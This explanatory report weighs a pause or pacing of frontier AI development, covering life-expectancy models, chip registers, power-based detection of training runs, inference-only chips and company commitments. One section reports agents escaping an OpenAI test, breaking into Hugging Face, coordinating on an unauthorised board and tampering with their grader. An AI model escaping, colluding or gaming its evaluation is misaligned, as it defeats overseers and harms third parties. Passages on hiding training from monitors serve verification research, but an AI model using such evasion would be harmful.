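His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that they could expect about 1,400 if everyone's chance of dying stayed as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years to the current 40, the risk would have to be below about 33%.

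Yudkowsky and Soares reject this choice in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a reply published with their book. They also want the benefits and would consider it a tragedy if people never built smarter-than-human minds, but they say the real alternative to rushing is taking the time to do it properly. So the more useful comparison is between launching now and launching later.

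A simple version needs three numbers. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers go ahead now, *Δ* the amount by which a pause lowers that chance, and *d* the share of people alive today who die of other causes during the pause. Without a pause, each person has a 1 − *p* chance of enjoying the benefits. With a pause, the chance is (1 − *d*) × (1 − *p* + *Δ*). The pause is better for people alive today if

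*Δ* > *d* × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *d*)

Suppose *p* is 20%, the top of the survey's average range. About 62 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, so *d* is about 0.76%. A one-year pause would then have to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.61 percentage points, from 20% to about 19.4%. If safety research reduced the risk by a tenth each year, a one-year pause would lower it by 2 points, more than three times the reduction needed.

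Bostrom uses a higher death rate. He turns the average of 40 remaining years into a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year, over three times the real number. At that rate the pause would have to lower the risk by 2.05 points, so it would only just fail. His full model also lets the length of the delay vary. It gives the best launch date as

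*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

where *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is negative, the model favours launching immediately.

In the model, the best delay is about eight months if the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. It is more than nine years if the initial risk is 50%, and zero if the risk is 5%. Very slow safety progress also favours launching at once, because waiting barely reduces the risk. The model overstates deaths in the first years, so it also overstates the harm of short pauses.

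The comparison changes a great deal if future generations count. People who die during a pause miss the benefits, but those not yet born lose little from a delay unless something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first and they never exist. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, *d* becomes a weighted average of 0.76% for people alive today and 0.1% for future generations.

| Weight given to future generations | Loss from a one-year pause (*d*) | Fall in risk needed, starting from 20% |
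|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 0.61 points |
| Half | 0.43% | 0.35 points |
| Nine-tenths | 0.17% | 0.13 points |
| All | 0.10% | 0.08 points |

Someone who gives all the weight to future generations would wait until the risk had fallen to about 1%. If the risk fell by a tenth each year, that would take 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model. A wait that long depends on safety research reducing the risk at the same rate for decades, which Belrose would doubt. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few per cent, and noted that people who cared only about their own survival should accept more.

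Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of his 2026 calculation, though his earlier work had emphasised them. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he wouldn't defend his focus on existing people as the correct view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks this caveat isn't enough, because policymakers could use the result anyway. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept a large chance of extinction in return for a very long life, and says a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. In Bostrom's analysis, old or seriously ill people have much more to gain from an early launch than healthy young people, so the two groups might disagree about whether to accept the risk.

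A pause might also delay less medicine than the calculation assumes. Existing AI already helps researchers develop drugs, and work on narrow biological models could continue under proposals such as Hendrycks's. Bostrom accepts that much longer delays would be worthwhile if effective anti-ageing treatments could be developed without superintelligence. But he warns that a pause could cause a recession and make people more pessimistic, which could increase conflict over limited resources.

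None of these figures supports a pause if pausing would raise the risk of catastrophe, as Belrose believes. *Δ* would then be negative, and a pause would fail the test no matter how much weight is given to future generations.

### Enforcement and concentration of power

A worldwide pause would need an authority strong enough to stop any government or company from breaking it. Belrose fears that such an authority could become a permanent global tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe. She would therefore oppose a pause even if it worked. Bostrom adds that governments might exempt their armed forces. AI work would then move into military programmes with less public oversight, where it could help someone seize power.

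A longer or broader pause would need a stronger authority to enforce it. For a short pause on the largest training runs, inspectors could concentrate on a limited number of very large data centres. But Belrose's figures imply that the hardware for a forbidden run would become 16 times cheaper over ten years, so inspectors would have to watch many more buildings and eventually much smaller computers. A race without a pause could also concentrate power in the winning company or government. The fear of tyranny is therefore a better argument against a long, comprehensive ban than against a short pause, unless the short pause keeps getting extended.

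### Would a pause ever end?

Writing on LessWrong in November, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argued in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI development probably would not recover from a pause. The author says that AI progress depends on steadily improving chips and on rising investment, which in turn depends on momentum, and cites the trouble at Nvidia that autumn as evidence of how easily investors lose confidence. If a pause broke that momentum, investors might not come back, and AI would advance only as fast as chips improved. The author considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and concludes that people should go ahead now.

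Bostrom describes another way a pause could become permanent. When the planned end date arrived, the danger would feel immediate and the benefits distant, so leaders might extend the pause repeatedly. Each new group of leaders could have its own reasons for delay if its members were always healthy enough to wait a few more decades.

Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, thinks a very long halt is unlikely. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares people who worry about one to a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put it out, in case they can never get warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters say, later generations will still want it. Past moratoriums give some support to both sides. Scientists resumed recombinant DNA research soon after a voluntary halt in 1974, but in many countries early opposition to human reproductive cloning led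 to lasting bans. AI has far greater commercial and military value than cloning, which makes a permanent halt less likely.

The fear that a pause would become permanent also conflicts with the fear of an overhang, because one pause could not easily lead to both an end to AI development and a jump by a factor of 225. If investment collapses during the pause, few extra chips build up, and progress resumes slowly. If companies keep buying chips and improving their methods, they have a strong incentive to restart. Opponents can still argue that either outcome would be bad, but a government designing a pause would have to decide which worried it more. Limiting the stock of chips reduces the jump at the end, while letting companies earn money from existing models helps the industry survive until it can restart.

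## Could a pause be verified and enforced?

If the United States and China agreed to stop all training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP but didn't trust each other, each would want to know where the other's chips were, what they were being used for, whether factories were making more, and whether research was continuing in secret. In a July 2026 letter that Zvi reproduced, AI company employees asked for pacing tools and wrote that the world lacked them. Some of these tools need only a political decision, while others have worked only in simulations.

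### Finding the chips

The two governments would need a register of AI chips listing each one's owner and location. Much of this information already exists. William Fithian, a statistics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that AI chips leave long paper trails because they are expensive. Manufacturers record their sales, and buyers report their purchases to the tax authorities, since a business that hid $10 million of computers would lose a large deduction. Inspectors could compare the register with manufacturers' sales, visit data centres to count the chips, and use timed signals to detect if any moved.

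Tax records would reveal much less about chips that a government was hiding, because armies don't claim tax deductions. Counting can also go wrong with private owners. When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, it found about 50,000 fewer processors than Megaspeed had imported.

### Checking what the chips are doing

The simplest rule would forbid all training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a temporary American pause could require companies to use all their compute for inference for customers. Inspectors would then only have to detect training, not measure the size of a run.

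In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) describes two ways to check this. An inspector could take a random sample of a data centre's recorded work and run it again with the approved model to see whether the results match. Or the operator could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a calculation followed the rules without revealing the data. Both methods check only the work the operator declares, so inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the chips' time. Lui supports this research but warns against relying on it alone. Checking that a training run stays within a limit is harder, but it would let some training continue, such as that of the narrow models Hendrycks would exempt.

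Measuring a data centre's electricity use is one way to check for AI training without relying on the operator's records. In most large training runs, the chips repeat a cycle about once a second, calculating at high power and then exchanging results at lower power. The building's power use therefore rises and falls in a rhythm that inference lacks. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations with two meter readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

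They then tested eight ways to hide the rhythm. The only one that worked was drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still revealed at least 87% of these runs. It also made learning less efficient, and in small experiments an equally good model took 93–267% more compute to train.

Nobody has tried this on a real data centre with many chips, and other work with a similar pattern would set off false alarms. Because the software looks for chips working in step, it might also miss reinforcement learning, which depends less on that.

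If neither side trusted such methods, they would have to use cruder ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests letting inspectors see everything the chips run or, as a last resort, switching the chips off and having the rival's inspectors confirm it. Governments could do this today, but they would lose the income from existing AI products.

### Watching chip production

Chip production is easier to monitor because few companies make the essential equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a factory that could make frontier AI chips today would be too large and complex to keep secret. Inspectors could work at the known plants and track chips from there, and governments could halt production at any plant they couldn't monitor.

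The lithography machines are also hard to move unnoticed. Each of ASML's most advanced machines ships in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. PauseAI's *Building the pause button* adds that the machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan. The switches could stop new chip production but would not affect existing chips.

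China would also have to let inspectors into its own chip plants. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-made chips supply about a third of the country's compute, so monitoring only TSMC and its suppliers would miss much of that compute.

### Detecting secret research

Monitoring chip use cannot reveal that someone is inventing a better training method on a few chips. MIRI's draft agreement would ban research that brings superintelligence closer, so inspectors would have to learn what people were working on. They could interview staff, and governments could protect and reward whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. These methods need no new technology, but they are the least dependable. A Chinese researcher who informed on a state programme would take a serious risk, and an American who informed on a classified project could go to prison.

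Secret research programmes can last a long time despite a treaty that bans them. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme after signing it. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the programme's scale from a scientist who defected in 1989.

### How hard is it to hide a large training run?

Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia's B200 chips, with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and assume they achieve 40% of that speed. The run would need

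10²⁶ / (2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 1.3 million chip-days. For power, Kimpson and colleagues assume 850 watts at peak for one accelerator board, plus 250 watts of constant overhead. That makes 1.1 kilowatts per chip, which is probably too low for a B200 with its share of servers and cooling.

| B200 chips | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | 1.1 megawatts |
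| 10,000 | 129 days | 11 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 13 days | 110 megawatts |

A site with 100,000 chips would be hard to hide, because few buildings use that much power and its cooling equipment and electrical substations would be visible in satellite images. A site with 1,000 chips would be easy to hide, but a frontier training run there would take years. The difficult case is a site with 10,000 chips. It would use 11 megawatts, as many ordinary factories and data centres do, so power records and satellite images might not distinguish it from its neighbours. Inspectors would be more likely to notice that 10,000 chips were missing from the register. The gap Nvidia found at Megaspeed was about five times that number, though Megaspeed denies sending chips to China, and the chips in the gap may not all be as fast as a B200.

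A government could instead hide the run inside a declared data centre. If it had to disguise the power use, and doing so slowed the run as much as it did in small experiments, 10,000 chips would take between 8 and 16 months to finish.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would probably not reach today's frontier. Fithian says OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. If those chips were B200s running at 40% of peak speed, the run would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 10,000 hidden chips about three and a half years. Hidden training therefore threatens a low compute limit sooner than it threatens a pause meant only to keep anyone from passing the current frontier.

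### The hardwired pause

Fithian is one of more than two dozen authors of a working paper from early October 2026 that proposes a "hardwired" pause. David Krueger of Evitable, another author, summarised it in November. The plan has four steps:

1. Governments halt production of chips that can train frontier models.
2. They register the existing chips and check that nobody uses them for forbidden training.
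3. Factories make "inference-only" chips instead, which can run approved models but are impractical for training.
4. As these become available, owners retire the older chips.

In Mint, Fithian and two of his co-authors write that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They would also allow internationally supervised centres where scientists could use training-capable chips for declared research.

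An inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training requires and inference doesn't, such as working out how to correct each weight. The strictest version fixes a model's weights permanently in the silicon. One such chip exists, the HC1 from the Canadian start-up Taalas. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports that the HC1 runs an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and, by the company's own untested figures, produces text 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200. Taalas had 25 employees and had spent only $30 million on research and development by its launch, according to The Next Platform (2026).

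Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters as the model in the HC1, so a frontier model would need many such chips working together. The HC1 also accepts small add-on sets of weights that adjust the model's behaviour, so fixing the main weights doesn't prevent all modification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that inference-only chips could be ready in one to four years. It warned that people could easily adapt some chips already sold for inference so that they can train models.

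The restriction to approved models matters as much as the restriction on training. Much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model to attempt problems. If inference-only chips could run any model, they could do this part while a small hidden cluster updated the weights. Chips limited to approved weights could not load the updated versions.

In September 2025, a group that included PauseAI's Joep Meindertsma proposed a "Compute Pause Button", which would leave training chips in use but control them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists tamper-proof caps on the number of operations, licences that a chip needs to keep working, and limits on how chips connect, along with a global register and production quotas. These controls would allow ordinary training below the threshold, most of which the hardwired pause would end. But they work only if nobody breaks them, whereas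 an attacker can't unlock training on a chip that lacks the necessary circuits.

The 2025 white paper acknowledges that the controls need more work. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each new chip. Each block would check for permission, so an attacker couldn't succeed by defeating just one. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) cites recent reviews that found enforcement features like these to be mostly policy proposals, not designs that engineers could build.

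### Could governments find 99.9% of the chips?

*The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger 2026) reports an analysis suggesting that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips. The paper trails that Fithian describes make this plausible for large American companies, but it is less plausible for China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, or 3.3% of a world total of about 20 million. That is 33 times the 0.1% that governments could miss worldwide if the claim were right.

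A register might still cover those chips. Smugglers hide them from American officials, but reselling them inside China isn't illegal, and Chinese officials could order the owners to declare them. The 99.9% figure is therefore believable only if both governments search their own territory honestly. It is little help in estimating how many chips one government could hide from the other, which is what a distrustful government would worry about.

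The share of chips that inspectors miss makes a large difference. The table uses the world total for the end of 2025, which has grown since. It assumes that one group controls all the missing chips and can connect them, and that each H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

| Share of chips missed | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
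| 0.1% | 20,000 | 145 days | 4 years |
| 1% | 200,000 | 14 days | 145 days |
| 3.3% | 660,000 | 4 days | 44 days |

If Krueger is right, the missing chips would take four years to complete a training run the size of Astra's, even under these generous assumptions. If the register tracked 99% of chips, the missing ones would take five months. In either case, they would exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within a day and a half, so a treaty with a limit that low would need a nearly perfect register.

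### Falling compute needs

These times shrink as training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, then after two years 1,000 B200s could train a model equal to today's 10²⁶ FLOP model in under five months. After ten years, the length of the proposed hardwired pause, a single B200 could do it in about three weeks.

Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, and small runs have benefited less from past improvements. But even if efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, a run of about seven months on 100 chips would be enough after a decade. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and searching for smaller clusters. Retiring the old chips would leave fewer to search for, though *How to Catch a GPU* notes that acquiring chips outside an agreement gets easier as the number needed falls.

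### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a frontier model gets its abilities without a training run, so nothing described above would detect the theft. During a pause, a country could use a stolen model to catch up with the frontier, but it could go further only if it had enough hidden chips to continue training the model. That training would take far less compute than starting from scratch.

Protecting weights is part of enforcing a pause. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make theft harder. Chips that ran only approved models would also limit what a thief could do with stolen weights, but only after most older chips were out of use.

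### Would enforcement require a surveillance state?

Constantin reports that Neuralink co-founder Max Hodak said enforcing Hendrycks's proposed pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This is an exaggeration for a limit near today's frontier. Inspectors would have to watch chip factories and large data centres, which belong to a few companies. A power meter on a building's supply cable doesn't record what users write, so it is much less intrusive than the billing records cloud companies already keep.

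The objection is stronger against MIRI's draft, which would require monitoring of anyone with more than 16 H100s, including many universities and small firms. Its ban on research would go further, since enforcing it could mean investigating what scientists discuss and publish. A pause at 10²⁶ FLOP would also move towards this kind of enforcement if it lasted long enough, because compute needs would fall. Inference-only chips could delay that, since inspectors wouldn't have to watch their owners as closely.

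### Why would either side comply?

Many influential people in the United States and China don't want a pause. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei called one "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Three days later, *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that Chinese AI researchers rejected even a slowdown and preferred targeted safeguards. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher who co-wrote the hardwired pause paper, told Nautilus that political willingness was possibly the hardest part.

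Suppose both governments signed anyway. Let *q* be the chance that one detects the other's secret run in time, *G* the cheater's gain if it succeeds, and *L* its loss if detection ends the agreement. Cheating pays, on average, if

(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *L*

The lowest detection rate that Kimpson and colleagues found after a day of readings was 87%. At that rate, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain from going undetected is more than 6.7 times the loss from being caught. Several months of readings should catch more runs, but the detection rate would be much lower at a site that inspectors didn't know about.

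The result depends mostly on how large each government believes *G*, the gain from cheating, to be. If a government thinks superintelligence would bring permanent military dominance, the gain is so large that hardly any inspection system could deter it. If it thinks a superintelligence would escape its control, *G* is negative and it has no reason to cheat. Better evidence about the danger could therefore improve compliance as much as better monitoring equipment.

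In Mint, the co-authors argue that governments would also consider the long run, because a state that cheats once loses the benefits of future cooperation. They admit that policymakers in both countries may not be patient enough for this. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly if China is determined to race.

No court could force either superpower to comply, so the main penalty for cheating would be the other side resuming training. This threat is a good deterrent while both sides still have their chips. If the United States caught China two months into a four-month run on 10,000 chips, it could finish a run of the same size on 100,000 chips in 13 days. The hardwired pause would weaken the deterrent as it retired the old chips. In its last years, 20,000 hidden chips could form one of the largest training clusters in the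 world, and the other side might need years to build a rival. The supervised research centres could serve as a reserve, but each government would then worry that the other might seize the centre it hosted.

### Nuclear and chemical treaties

*AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, borrows an idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Negotiators limited Iran's enrichment equipment so that, if it abandoned the deal, it would need about a year to produce enough uranium for a bomb, which gave other countries time to respond. A pause that left training chips in place would allow a breakout within weeks, while removing them could extend this to years.

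The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that an AI treaty would fail because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when that treaty took effect, and four more have acquired them since. The article says American military protection, not the treaty, persuaded most allies to go without them. The treaty's record is better than this suggests, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and only North Korea joined and then left to build a bomb. But a few holdouts could do more damage to an AI pause than to the nuclear treaty. A new nuclear power needs more uranium or plutonium for every bomb, while a country that trains one dangerous model can copy it as often as it likes.

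Nuclear inspectors also have a fixed quantity to look for, whereas the compute needed for a given AI model shrinks each year. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer comparison in one respect, because its inspectors visit civilian factories that make useful products, as AI inspectors would visit commercial data centres. Its members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. But investigators found that Syria used nerve gas in 2017, four years after it joined. Members can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years, partly because accusing another government is politically risky. The armed forces that gave up chemical weapons also had little use for them, while governments on both sides of an AI pause would give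 up something they consider extremely valuable.

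## Can AI companies slow down by themselves?

A company can slow its own work without a treaty, and several have made conditional commitments to do so. These are promises to stop training or releasing models if one reaches a stated level of capability before stated safeguards are ready. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), contains an early and unusual example. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival comes close to building AGI first.

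A conditional commitment requires little of a company until the danger appears, so companies can agree to one even if they disagree about how soon that will be. But the company usually sets the thresholds, runs the tests and can rewrite the promise. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared these commitments to a rough first version of a product that a company releases early and then improves. He expected them to be vague at first and to change often.

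### What Anthropic promised and withdrew

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

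Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on a published safety roadmap and risk reports, with provisions for outside review.

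Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic's argument about pausing alone is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023. The company had hoped the rest of the industry would come to agree about the risks, and it withdrew its promise to pause when that didn't happen. Such a promise matters most when rivals are close behind, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to drop it.

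### The Hugging Face incident and the staff letter

About 1,200 AI agents escaped during an OpenAI test, and hundreds of them took part in the resulting intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. Roughly 95% of the agents ran an unreleased research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the software that was grading them. Holland & Knight calls this the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

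On 28 July, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for tools to pace automated AI research. The letter does not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. A signatory could still want development to continue at full speed for now. On 29 July, Sam Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development, according to Axios.

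The companies also stopped some of their own work:

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The pause lasted two weeks, and Astra came out in September |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier reinforcement learning | The training pause lasted several weeks |
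| Late September | OpenAI | Training and tool use for its most capable models, apart from exempted work | Unclear |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of pre-training for its next model, and general release of new frontier models | Pre-training is due to start in January |

It is unclear whether OpenAI has fully resumed the training it paused in September. It had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by 26 November, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. The releases don't show when OpenAI trained the models.

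### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development: AI had begun to speed up work on the next generation of AI, and the July incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

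He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show those dangers, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

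1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

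Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said OpenAI would take the first step too. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis endorsed a version of the proposal within hours. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's version would not have prevented the July incident, because the agents were mostly running a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

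### What the companies had done by December

The first step has begun. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported on 30 November that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic. But Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

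With good access, outsiders can estimate how fast a company's AI is improving. In a separate investigation, METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks for its November report. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted parts of the report, which makes METR's work harder to check. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

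The finding also bears on Anthropic's remaining commitments. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own assessment, so the company will still judge whether it has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic is delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident caused the delay. Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and more than 100 others are due to follow. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para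 frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The delay is small compared with the acceleration. If a company moves at twice last year's speed and stops completely for six weeks, it still makes as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 21 months at the old speed. Anthropic has not stopped completely, since research on other projects can continue. But Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could still lose its place in six weeks.

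The second step has barely started. By early December, no companies appeared to have agreed on a limit to the pace of development. OpenAI has proposed measuring the pace by how well its models predict text after pre-training, but this would miss much of the improvement from reinforcement learning, which comes later. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

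### Why slowing down alone is unstable

Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100. If they go at the same speed, each gets 50. If one races while the other slows, the racer gets 70 and the other gets 30. Each company that races also adds 10 to each company's expected losses from accidents.

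| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 20, B gets 60 |
| A races | A gets 60, B gets 20 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

Company A gets 10 more by racing than by slowing down, whatever Company B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 30 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had slowed down.

Verification can change this if the companies face the choice repeatedly. Suppose each slows until it catches the other racing, and then races in every later round. A company that cheats gains 10 in the first round and loses 20 in every later one. Cheating then brings no net gain if the company values each round at least a third as much as the one before. If the other company took two rounds to notice, that threshold would rise from a third to 58%. Embedded evaluators could therefore help by detecting cheating sooner.

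But evaluators need something they can measure. AI Futures Project suggests that auditors check whether each company devotes a minimum share of its compute to safety. The company would publish nearly all the code and results from that compute, so if it secretly used the compute to improve its models' capabilities, its rivals would get the work too.

Repeated rounds don't help companies cooperate if one round decides the race. A company that expects recursive self-improvement to give the winner a permanent lead has little to fear from later retaliation, so voluntary slowing is least stable when many advocates think it matters most.

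A law could get both companies to slow down without repeated rounds. In the example, a penalty above 10 for racing would make slowing the better choice for both companies if the penalty were certain. If regulators caught only half of the violations, the penalty would have to exceed 20. Liability could have the same effect by making a racing company pay for more of the harm it causes to outsiders. Amodei and Zvi both want to keep liability but don't think it is enough. One problem is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

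Whether a company slows down also depends on what it believes about the danger and about its rivals. If a company's own racing added more than 20 to its expected losses, it would do better to slow even if its rival didn't. Companies that keep racing may think the danger is smaller than that, or trust themselves to handle it better than their rivals would. A company that is unsure about its rivals could pause first and resume if nobody follows, as Irving suggests. In the example, one failed attempt leaves the company 10 worse off, while each later round in which both companies slow is worth 20 more than a round in which both race.

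Real competition involves more than two companies, so a single holdout can spoil an agreement. Amodei says this is why self-regulation isn't enough. In November he proposed that Congress require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Regulators could also block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their capabilities.

### Competition law

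An American company can slow down on its own without breaking competition law, but an agreement with a rival might be illegal. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to limit output or innovation. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised the problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated, verified pause.

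*Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI paper, describes four versions of a coordinated pause. In the first, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree to pause under certain conditions, and in the third, they agree to pause when any model fails an auditor's tests. These two agreements are the most likely to raise competition problems. In the fourth, the law requires a company to test its models and pause if it finds dangerous capabilities, so rivals don't need to reach an agreement.

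Holland & Knight says an existing law on joint research offers only partial protection. American regulators withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and were still working on a replacement in February 2026, according to American Action Forum. But Miller, a competition lawyer, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Telling a rival about a security flaw, for example, is much easier to defend than agreeing when to release the next model. Lawfare warns that even a small chance of prosecution can deter cautious companies from useful cooperation.

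Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, and officials responded coldly. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity on 15 September (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By 7 October the Trump administration had dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The case for an exemption is good when companies want to share safety information, but weaker when they want to limit the pace of development, because a law could do that for every company without letting the largest ones choose the terms.

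### Safety or market position?

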